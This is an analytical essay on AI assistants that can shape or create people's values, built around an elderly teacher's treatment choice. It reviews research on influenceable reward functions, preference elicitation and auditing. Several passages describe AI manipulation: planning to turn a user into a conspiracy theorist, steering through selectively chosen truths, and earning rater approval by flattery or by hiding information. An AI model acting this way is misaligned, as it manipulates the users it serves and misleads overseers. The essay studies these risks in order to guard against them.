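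*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then eventually asks it for fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than keeping up her good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

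Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a changeable cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the state of the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The teacher's situation is ambiguous because A scores higher under one of her possible reward functions and B scores higher under the other.

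Their main example concerns Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the AI stops. His two reward functions are:

| | AI shows a conspiracy theory | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob holds at that moment. The first exposure costs 100, and each later one earns 100. Over n steps:

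Always showing conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200

Always doing nothing: 10n

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and conversion scores 0. Over three, conversion scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the highest average possible without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They think recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are scored much like this.

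Scoring the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out with ordinary views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later changes his mind by chance, it will draw him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

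An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI will push him into poetry to serve this ambition, and he will then hate being a poet. It will keep encouraging him because it still evaluates his life by his original ambition, which he no longer has.

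### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change the person. The table shows what the AI should do under each objective for Bob, if he starts out ordinary, and for Derek.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he holds at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Those he holds at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
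| Initial | Those he holds at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have held at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Those he holds at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those he holds now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
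| Privileged | One set that the designers pick | Depends on their pick | Depends on their pick |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

They concluded that every objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Judging outcomes by a person's final preferences gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. Under that objective, even a single exposure is worthwhile, because it changes Bob into someone who will score it at 100 in retrospect. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence either, because clickbait brings an immediate reward and the loss of trust comes later.

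ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, and the "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π passes if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, π₀:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

The AI picks a passing policy that it cannot improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. The AI cannot meet this standard by steering the teacher, because the value it steers her away from still counts. Suppose that without the AI her doctor would arrange A. The AI may not lead her to B, even if she would come to want B wholeheartedly, because B scores 40 and A scores 90 under the value that puts length of life first. But the AI may start an exercise programme that makes the ten years easier, because that would score higher under both values.

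This protection has two drawbacks. It favours whatever would happen without the AI. If the doctor would have arranged B instead, the AI could not lead her to A. The test also becomes harder to pass as AI becomes more capable. If an AI could talk her into hating exercise, that would be another value she could come to hold, and the exercise programme would fail the test because of it.

No formula of this kind can give the intuitively right answer every time. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so an objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike. People who would protect Bob but nudge Diana are relying on something else, such as a view about which state of mind is more trustworthy.

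### With no preference at the start

Unlike Bob and Derek, the teacher has no initial preference for the AI to override or preserve, so an AI using real-time scoring faces no initial penalty for shaping her values. Bob's initial dislike of conspiracy theories means that converting him gives the AI no advantage over the first two steps. If he had no view at first and scored everything at zero, conversion would win by 100 to 0 over the same two steps. People with unformed values are therefore the easiest to steer under this kind of scoring.

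Scoring by the teacher's initial preferences doesn't work, because she has none. A developer might use her first answer instead, but this would lock in whatever the first question happened to produce. The natural-shifts objective would use the values she would have formed without the AI. Those might come from a long talk with her daughter or from five minutes with a hurried surgeon, and that conversation with the surgeon is not obviously a better source than the AI.

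ParetoUD still works because it never gave the initial preference a special role. But a common objection to manipulation is harder to make. Bob can complain that the AI went against what he wanted, but the teacher had no earlier preference for it to go against. If the AI wrongs her, the wrong must lie in how it led her to a value or in what she lost by not forming the other one.

### Weighing the selves she might become

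Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for people whose values will change during their lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Applied to the teacher's possible selves, with weight w on the self that puts length of life first, this gives:

A: 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

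B: 40w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 30w

A wins if w is more than about 44 per cent. If both selves count equally, A averages 60 and B averages 55.

If only her actual selves count, the AI could meet this standard by steering her. Leading her to put length of life first makes w equal to 1, so A wins, while leading her to put independence first makes w equal to 0, so B wins. Counting both possible selves prevents this, but the result then depends on whether they use the rating scale the same way. If the self that puts independence first had rated B at 85 instead of 70, B would win. Carroll and colleagues note that such comparisons between selves are controversial, and that each version of Bob could keep inflating his numbers to outvote the other.

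Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that adding up separate selves ignores what unites them as one person. The teacher may prefer a life that makes sense as a whole to one with the best average across those selves.

### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists, who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, would instead try to work out what the teacher would prefer if nothing distorted her thinking. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists study the shell but simply assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

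Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. As with the casino players, whose choices and prices disagreed, the gap does not show which answer is wrong. In another experiment, workers picked a snack to eat a week later, and they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of day when they chose is not a reason to prefer either a Mars bar or an apple next week.

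Some mistakes are clear. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that picks the more expensive one has almost certainly made a mistake. We can tell because the options have an objective ranking, which the mug and the snacks lack.

Infante and colleagues find the same difficulty in the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudges" that make people better off "as judged by themselves". One of their examples is a cafeteria whose customers choose whatever the director displays most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein say these customers lack well-formed preferences, so the director cannot give them what they would have chosen anyway. But it is unclear which of the customers' own judgements the director should use. Thaler and Sunstein define bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited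 cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The teacher could have all of these and still need to decide how much independence is worth.

Defenders of this approach reply that one can correct a person's mistakes without believing in a second agent inside her. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that one prominent defender, the philosopher Daniel Hausman, does not fully endorse the view they attack. The reply is convincing for electricity prices but does not help with the teacher, who has made no mistake to correct. An AI could also meet this standard while steering her, by telling her only true things but choosing which facts to dwell on, so that the value she ends up with rests on no mistake.

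Another response is to stop looking for hidden preferences. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies economists' approaches by which of two principles they use to infer what is good for people. One is that what is good for someone does not vary with irrelevant context, and the other is that the person's own choices are authoritative. Sugden leans towards the second. According to Jason Collins's review, *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to base economics on agreements that people could make with each other instead of on utilitarianism. In that book, Sugden argues that people benefit from having more opportunities to get what they might want. His argument would require the AI to keep both A and B open, but would not stop it from steering the teacher towards one of them.

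### Why reflection may have no single result

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. This view is appealing because it allows her to be wrong about her own values. But someone has to specify the idealisation. If a robot's goal is written in its program, engineers can give it more knowledge and check that the goal stays the same, but people have no such record of their goals. On this view, whatever values the idealised person ends up with are the right ones, so there is nothing independent to check them against.

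Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right kind of idealisation:

- **Use the facts alone.** The idealised person could simply know everything. But she may reach different values if she learns the same things in a different order, and full information does not tell her how to settle a conflict between two things she cares about.
- **Use her present views about how to reflect.** These views may conflict or be mistaken. If her favourite method of reflection told her to give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably reject the method.
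- **Use the views she would have after idealisation.** This is circular, and almost any process can pass. Someone who brainwashed a person into wanting only paperclips could probably also get him to see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Carlsmith also describes an altruist who knows that a certain novel, though free of falsehoods and errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. He would now call that change brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would call it insight. One possible test is to treat a method as suspect if it could have persuaded him of anything. But people become attached to their home town or family through a process that could have attached them to a different one, and some manipulation would pass the test because it works only with particular content.

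An AI that decides which memoir the teacher reads first could lead her to either value and then count her endorsement as proof that it helped her reflect. Her current views about how to reflect are a better check. If she says before the year begins that she wants to hear both sides and talk to her daughter, the AI cannot change that request afterwards. But this protects her only to the extent that those views are already settled, and the AI could also shape them if it helped her write the request.

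Carlsmith allows that different kinds of reflection might lead to the same conclusions, or to conclusions that overlap enough to be useful. He doubts that many idealised versions of himself would want to fill the universe with helium, and almost any reflection would lead the teacher to reject pointless pain. Where the results differ, he thinks no hypothetical self can settle the question for a person, and that she has to take part in creating herself.

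### Aspiration, commitment and transformation

Three philosophers have described how a person might do this without already having the value she ends up with. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value they only partly understand, such as a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student cannot yet justify the effort by her love of the music, but she acts on what she understands of its value and expects to understand more later. The teacher could aspire in this way to live well with help from others, although the idea now mostly makes her uncomfortable.

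Callard's account covers how a person acquires a value as well as whether she ends up approving of it. If the AI changed the teacher while she was thinking about other things, she would not have aspired to anything, however pleased she was with the result. An AI that steers people would therefore find this standard harder to meet than one that required only their endorsement. But the AI could still plant the idea of a value and praise every step the teacher took towards it, and her effort would be real. The account also offers little help to a person who has not yet begun to aspire to either value.

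Ruth Chang studies choices that a person's reasons leave open, like the graduate's choice between law and music. In a 2009 paper on the sources of reasons, she argues that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason by committing herself. The teacher could commit herself to being someone who guards her independence. She would then have a new reason to choose B, without having discovered that B was better all along.

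The AI cannot commit on her behalf, so in one sense the decision stays with her. But the AI can influence what she commits to, by telling her too early that her reasons have run out or by asking her to commit just after an upsetting conversation about her father. If she committed because of an answer falsely presented as hers, as in experiments on choice blindness, her commitment would feel just as sincere. Commitment can explain why her value has authority once she has chosen it, but the conditions under which she commits need a separate check.

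In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences, such as becoming a parent, that teach people things they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child cannot know what it will be like for her, and she will later judge the decision by different values. Paul suggests that people can decide partly by asking whether they want to discover what that new life is like and who they would become.

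The teacher has never depended on daily help, and a year of it might change her. If she decides by whether she wants to find out how, her later gratitude doesn't count, so the AI gains nothing by making her grateful. But the AI could still make one future sound more interesting than the other. The standard is also unclear in her case, since growing old independently might change her just as much.

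### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should not take a person's preferences as its target when those preferences can really change. If she changes because she has learned something, her later preferences are better informed. If she changes through drift, an act of will or a transformation, they are no more rational than the earlier ones. They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards for its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. For a general-purpose AI, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who:

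- does not assume she knows what someone values, or that a preference from one setting applies in another
- accepts that some options may not be comparable, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best
- gives weight to the person's values as well as her immediate requests
- lets those values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them
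- respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

An assistant that followed these norms would discuss both the grandchildren and the teacher's father, and would not decide privately which value to encourage. The norms regulate how the assistant behaves while she forms a value, without determining which value she should form.

Steering the teacher would not meet this standard, because her approval does not define good assistance. A surgeon who operates without consent has done wrong even if the patient is later grateful. But the rule against manipulation requires a definition of manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values.

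An AI could also influence the people who judge it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training AI on human judgements of how an ideal assistant behaves. They argue that existing methods already do something similar, since raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than whether it suits their own lives. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters make these judgements after reading the reply, so the usual training resembles scoring by final preferences. A model can then earn approval by flattering raters or hiding information from them. Over time, an AI with millions of users could change what the public expects of a good assistant.

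### Conditions on influence

Kanwal and Tran try to limit an AI's influence more directly. They treat influence on preferences as unavoidable and set five conditions on it, three of which an AI could meet fairly easily by steering the teacher:

| Condition | What it requires | Could steering satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, sense of identity and broader values do not conflict too much | Yes, by making her care less about one side of the conflict |
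| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she would not much prefer to have gone another way | Yes, because the AI helps form the preferences that judge it |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would be under a baseline policy | Mostly no, if someone else sets the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | The AI does not make her factual beliefs less accurate | Yes, by choosing which truths to mention |
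| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is of her preferences, the more it protects her future options | Partly, because steering her makes the AI more certain |

Under the last condition, the AI would have to be careful with the teacher while her preferences were unclear. Once it had steered her to a firm preference for A, it would be more confident about what she wanted and would have less reason to protect her other options. Kanwal and Tran say that while the AI is uncertain, it should also avoid narrowing her ability to change her values. That would rule out much of the steering, but the AI's estimate of its uncertainty would need an outside check.

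Bounded influence is the strongest of the five because it does not depend on what the teacher thinks afterwards. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as the distance d between her expected preferences under the AI's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

They limit both the size of each step and the total over time. But the formula compares averages, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can when researchers measure the effect of a question. The formula could therefore show no influence from an AI that tossed a coin to decide which value to push her towards. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change in the probabilities of the ways her preferences could develop, which would include this case.

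The baseline also needs careful thought when a value is unformed. If the baseline is a world in which nobody talks to the teacher about the decision, even a balanced conversation counts as influence, because it helps her form a view. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly in some cases, such as addiction, and suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison for an educational AI. They also leave the limits and the choice of distance open, and do not claim their five conditions are the only reasonable ones.

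Developers could get the missing baseline by comparing the AI with human advisers who follow the norms for a good assistant, such as nurses who have time to talk and no stake in the result. Suppose that 55 per cent of people like the teacher come to prefer A after talking to these advisers, and 90 per cent do after a year with the AI. The difference would give the developers a reason to investigate the AI's conversations, even if everyone was grateful for them, though it would not prove that A is wrong for any of these people.

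## Asking in a way that helps a person form a value

An assistant that follows good norms still has to ask the retired teacher something when she faces a decision. If tests suggest that she already has a ranking, a plain question is enough. If they suggest that she has none, the assistant's questions will help to create one, so it needs to ask in a way it can defend afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues draw a similar distinction among people's ratings of chatbot replies. They advise developers to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, but to handle constructed preferences by asking better questions and interpreting the answers cautiously.

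### A building code for preferences

Gregory and colleagues argue that survey designers should work like architects, who build something that has to stand up, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) uses the same comparison and proposes a "building code" of guidelines for reducing known faults in how people construct preferences. According to *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002), a preference meets the code if the person has thought about it as thoroughly as the question's importance warrants, using a process that others can inspect. An hour's conversation is therefore suitable for a decision about medical care but excessive for choosing a film.

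The right way to ask also depends on whether the purpose is to predict a preference or to help design one. A film service that wants to predict what people will watch should question them under the conditions in which they will choose, including any hurry or distraction. An assistant helping the teacher design a preference should try to remove such influences. Carenini and Poole add that records of past behaviour suit prediction better than design. If the teacher once picked a care home by ruling out everything more than half an hour from her daughter, her choice is little evidence of how she would weigh distance against privacy.

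Gregory and colleagues developed their constructive approach for environmental damage, such as a pollutant that someone has dumped into Lake Michigan. It has four steps:

1. **Structure the problem.** Experts describe the damage, and three to ten small groups of affected people list what matters to them about it, such as scenery, genetic diversity and fishing jobs.
2. **Assess the values.** Each group scores the possible levels of each kind of damage from 0 to 100, then decides how much weight each kind should get.
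3. **Calculate the total.** The analyst combines the scores and converts them to dollars, using an item with a known price, such as a ton of lost fish.
4. **Test the result.** The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which ones change the total.

They knew of nobody who had yet used these techniques for contingent valuation, so they support their method with arguments and with experiments on parts of the process. They accept that the method would affect the values it elicits, as every method does. Its advantage is that it leaves a record of what people took into account.

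When one person has not yet formed a value, the same approach leads to eight steps: state the decision, draw out her basic values, supply missing objectives and facts, make the trade-offs explicit, ask in more than one way, show her the conflicts, let her revise or decline, and ask again later.

### Stating the decision and starting from her values

Suppose the teacher's doctor offers a treatment that would probably give her ten years of life, but its side effects would leave her needing daily help. Without it, she can expect eight independent years. Waiting up to three months to start would change neither figure. The assistant begins by telling her what she has to decide, by when, who will act on her answer, and what will happen if she doesn't answer.

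People may refuse to answer a question that does not match the real decision. In a 1990 study that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35 per cent of respondents either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or answered "nothing", though they valued it highly on other scales. Gregory and colleagues think many people reject such questions because they do not believe they are responsible for paying for damage that others caused. The researchers would instead ask what the loss is worth and leave voters or the courts to decide who pays.

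But stating the decision can also limit the options a person considers. Carenini and Poole describe value-focused thinking, an approach the decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out in 1992. Most people who receive a job offer compare it with their present job. Keeney would have them first work out what they want from a job, and then consider which jobs to look for. Similarly, if the assistant asks the teacher what matters to her before it describes the options in detail, she might think of a lower dose, or a flat near her daughter.

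The assistant can then separate what she wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means to something else. If she says she must stay in her house, it can ask what the house gives her. She might say privacy, which other homes could offer too. But people who are asked to defend an answer they never gave can come to believe it, so the assistant should check that it has understood her before it asks why.

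### Supplying what she leaves out

People forget much of what matters to them, even in important decisions. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list their objectives for a decision, then to tick every relevant one on a master list of about thirty. The students matched the ticked objectives to their own lists, which showed how many they had left out.

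| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Missed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school, with a week's delay before ranking | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 |

In the second study, 35 per cent of students missed the objective they later ranked as most important. The internship students were making a real decision and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but they still missed more than half of their objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives at 6.8 on average and the ones they had thought of at 7.4. A similar gap appeared at Seagate Software, where twelve executives individually named an average of 36 per cent of the objectives that the group later accepted.

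These results do not show whether the students recognised objectives they already had or adopted them from the list. When Bond and colleagues asked for the ratings, they included a made-up objective, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, which suggests that students rated with care. But it had not been on the list they ticked, so its score does not show whether a list can persuade people to adopt an objective. Students ticked only about half of the items, which is some evidence that they did not simply adopt everything listed. Bond and colleagues also had no direct evidence that missing objectives led to worse decisions.

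Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested several ways to help people list their objectives. In a study of 158 students choosing a business school, some saw four examples, mostly about reputation, before writing their own lists. They missed 10.8 relevant objectives on average, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The examples seem to have fixed their attention on one kind of objective. Broad headings such as "personal costs" did not have this drawback, but students who saw them at the start still missed just as many objectives as those who had no help.

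Warning people that they had probably missed some objectives worked better. In a study of 295 students, those asked only to review their lists added an average of 0.55 objectives. Those who first read that people usually miss more than half added 2.77, and those who also had to find at least nine more added 4.87. Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones, but the warning may have raised these ratings because it said that the objectives people miss are just as important as those they list.

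These results suggest that an assistant should first let the teacher list her concerns unaided. It can then tell her that most people miss some, offer broad headings, and show her a list of other patients' concerns only at the end. That list will still influence her. If it has six items about comfort and one about family, she may think more about comfort than she otherwise would. The assistant should therefore record which concerns she raised herself and which she took from the list.

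She may also lack facts. Gregory and colleagues propose that experts supply these, so that people can express their values without mastering the science. Asking what a person already assumes also helps. In one air-quality study, people offered about the same amount for better health, for better visibility and for all the improvements together, apparently because they assumed that cleaner air would improve both health and visibility. The teacher might similarly assume that daily help means a nursing home. Correcting that assumption is useful, but an assistant that corrects only the assumptions that count against the treatment will push her towards it.

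### Making the trade-offs explicit

People often avoid weighing one good thing against another. One of the building code's remedies for this is a technique called swing weights, in which a person compares the amounts actually at stake. If the assistant asks whether long life or independence matters more, the teacher might say long life, but the treatment would add only two years. With swing weights, the assistant asks her to imagine living eight years with daily help, and then asks whether she would first extend the eight years to ten or end the need for help. If she would end the need for help first, that change gets 100 points. She then scores the two extra years relative to it, perhaps at 70.

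The assistant can point out that, at 35 points a year, the treatment would have to add about 2.9 years (100 ÷ 35) to make up for the loss of independence. If that sounds wrong to her, she can change the score. Gregory and colleagues recommend many checks of this kind. For example, someone who says that one improvement is twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third, should agree that the first is eight times as good as the third.

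Some research supports breaking a decision into parts. Gregory and colleagues cite findings that people who judge a complex option as a whole use fewer of its features than they think they do. They also cite a review by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which found that simple combinations of people's judgments of the parts accurately predict the value of the whole when that value is known.

The numbers can still mislead, because adding up scores is valid only if the value of one feature does not depend on another. Two extra years may be worth much more to the teacher if she is independent, so she would need to score them again if the treatment's side effects changed. Some people also find it repugnant to put numbers on such things. The teacher does not need a precise score anyway, since any figure below 100 favours refusing the treatment. Once she is sure her figure is below 100, more questions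 would influence her without helping her decide.

Practice may also help. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people learn the weighting tasks and practise them on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. The resulting weights seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important feature too much weight in a choice. But only two people took part, both managers of oyster habitats.

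### Asking twice and letting her decline

To see whether the teacher's answer depends on the question, the assistant can change which option it mentions first, ask for a choice one day and a score another day, or describe the same facts as gains and then as losses. It should not trust a method just because it gives the steadiest answers. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies comparing how context affects the prices people say they would pay and the choices they make. It predicts that prices will be steadier only where market prices can inform people's answers. A price can therefore be steady because people know what things cost, and independence has no market price.

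Designers also have to choose which comparisons to make, and there are infinitely many. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this choice requires a theory of what values are. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer might ask about honesty when the truth is unkind, or about keeping a promise under pressure, but he has to know what integrity is to choose these questions. An assistant that asks the teacher only about years and independence likewise assumes that those are the values at stake.

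If her answers conflict, the assistant should show her both, in her own words, along with the questions that produced them. Fischhoff argues that the better people understand what shapes their inferences about what they want, the more likely those inferences are to be right. She may then find that one answer rested on a misunderstanding, or that she cares about something neither question mentioned.

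Showing people conflicts in their answers can also pressure them to remove those conflicts. Gregory and colleagues suggest that when groups reach different totals, the analyst could ask each group whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer together. This may be reasonable when a court needs one figure, but agreement reached this way is weak evidence of what each group valued. The teacher doesn't need a single figure, so the assistant should tell her she can leave both answers as they are.

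She also needs to be able to decline to answer. Gregory and colleagues treat refusals as a problem for a survey to minimise. Designers can reasonably remove a reason for refusing, for example by no longer asking people to pay for someone else's pollution, but they should keep the option, because a refusal may be the most accurate answer a person can give. She is free to decline only if doing so has no bad consequences for her, so the assistant should not keep asking or apply a default without telling her.

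Asking again after a few weeks gives any temporary shift time to fade. The second interviewer should not begin by reminding her of what she said, since she may repeat it to be consistent. Delay becomes a problem if her health changes, and time alone may not bring missing concerns to mind, as the internship students found.

### Interviews by language models

A language model can carry out most of these steps at little cost. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new questions. Each of the 388 participants gave their views on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 used open questions, yes-or-no questions or test cases it invented.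 People in comparison groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles only, labelled examples.

The researchers scored each method by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. Interviews did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions outperformed paragraphs in every comparison, though not all the differences were statistically significant. People generally found interviews no more demanding than writing. Test cases also exposed conflicts that a paragraph would have hidden. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

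Li and colleagues describe the aim of elicitation as minimising

E[α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))]

Here s is what the person tells the system, and C(s) is the time and effort it takes her. Her preferences are f, the system's predictions of them are f̂(s), and A measures how far the two disagree. The constants α and β set the weight of each part. The formula treats f as fixed, whatever the interviewer asks. But if the interview changes her preferences, the experiment compares the predictions with her new preferences. An interviewer that talked people into approving of bread theft and then predicted their approval would score very well.

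Li and colleagues checked for this kind of influence. They compared the share of "yes" answers to each new question among people whom GPT-4 had interviewed and people who had written a paragraph, and saw no shift. This is some evidence that the interviews did not push people in one direction more than writing did. But it doesn't show that the interviews created no values, because the people who wrote paragraphs had also just worked out their preferences. Opposite shifts could also have cancelled out. The groups were small too, with about 75 people interviewed and 25 writing. If each group were evenly split between yes and no, the difference between their shares would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

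Earp and colleagues cite AI agents built from interviews with 1,052 people, but these leave the same question open, because everyone whose answers the agents reproduced had been interviewed. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would interview. Better interviewing would make it more important to have a comparison group of people who were not interviewed, since a skilled interviewer may also be more persuasive.

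More capable models could shorten the interview by starting from what similar people want. Carenini and Poole warned about this in 2002, when researchers were already grouping users by their preferences and asking each new user only enough questions to find the right group. The prediction might be accurate, but the person would have had less chance to construct the preference herself, and might neither understand nor accept advice based on the prediction. Carenini and Poole suggested detailed explanations as a partial substitute for constructing the preference, though they reported no experiment. Their concern is strongest for unfamiliar decisions like the teacher's.

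### The moral graph

In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed using such interviews to collect values from many people. A language model talks with each participant about a difficult situation and asks what they would pay attention to in order to choose well. It summarises the answer as a value, which the participant can correct. Other participants then compare pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The values and these judgements form a network called the moral graph.

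All three also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which gives reasons for collecting values in this form. A ranking can show that someone puts career above relationships, but not whether ambition or social pressure is why. Edelman and colleagues favour "thick" models of value, which also represent a person's reasons and how her values support each other. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant finds out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

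For the teacher, a conversation like this could bring out why independence matters to her. But the moral graph has no step that compares people who were interviewed with people who weren't. A participant who approves the model's summary may have held the value beforehand, formed it while talking or accepted a well-written draft. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to interviewers that open with different examples and checking whether the groups end up with different values. The judgements of wisdom come from other people, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on the participant's own approval. They could inform the teacher's choice without giving anyone else the right to make it.

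### A care decision from start to finish

The following case is invented. On 2 March the assistant tells the teacher about the decision and the three-month limit, and asks what matters to her. She names her grandchildren, her house and not being a burden. When the assistant warns her that most people leave something out, she adds being able to choose when she gets up. She ticks privacy and pain on a list of other patients' concerns, and the assistant marks both as its own suggestions. She also says she dreads a nursing home. Two days later the assistant passes on the doctor's explanation that daily help would mean a carer for an hour each morning.

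On 5 March she gives the end of daily help 100 points and the two extra years 70. The assistant then asks about the treatment in two ways, four days apart:

| | First wording, 6 March | Second wording, 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "With the treatment you would probably live ten years instead of eight, with help every day. Would you have it?" | "Without the treatment you would probably have eight independent years instead of ten with daily help. Would you turn it down?" |
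| Answer | Yes | Yes |
| Her reason | She would see her youngest grandchild finish school | She does not want a stranger to wash her |

The two answers contradict each other. Each wording may have brought a different concern to mind, or she may tend to agree with whatever the assistant proposes. To check, it shows her both answers and asks her to pick between two cards that describe the options in the same format. She says she cannot choose yet. The assistant does not break the tie with her scores from 5 March, which favour refusing, because they are only one more answer. It saves this record, which she can read and correct:

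- **Status:** no settled ranking. She accepted the treatment under one wording and refused it under the other, and declined to choose between the cards.
- **Provisional decision:** do not start the treatment yet. Begin an exercise programme, which would help her under either option, and arrange for her to meet someone who has a morning carer.
- **Reason for waiting:** the doctor says a delay of up to three months will not affect the outcome.
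- **Review:** 25 May, with a nurse who has not seen her answers and who shows the cards in random order.
- **If she has not decided by 2 June:** waiting will start to reduce the benefit of the treatment, so further delay will favour refusing it. She knows this.

If she refuses the treatment in May however the nurse words the question, the record should say that she prefers eight independent years and that she formed this preference during these conversations. Her doctor can still act on it. If her answers still conflict, the assistant should not average them. She can still choose, perhaps by committing to one kind of life, or ask her doctor or daughter to help. If she became too ill to answer before the review, her family would know that she had been undecided, instead of receiving a single answer that depended on how the question was worded.

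### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant does this well should look for five things:

- **Unasked controls.** The developer compares later choices by people the assistant interviewed with those of similar people it did not, and gives both groups the same facts.
- **Varied wording.** The assistant randomly varies the order and description of the options, and the developer reports the results for each version separately.
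- **A real option to decline.** People can say "I don't know" or "not now" without repeated prompting, and they know what will happen if they do. If almost nobody declines a hard question, the auditor should find out why.
- **A log of what the assistant suggested.** It shows who first raised each concern, which facts and examples the assistant chose, and what the person said before seeing them.
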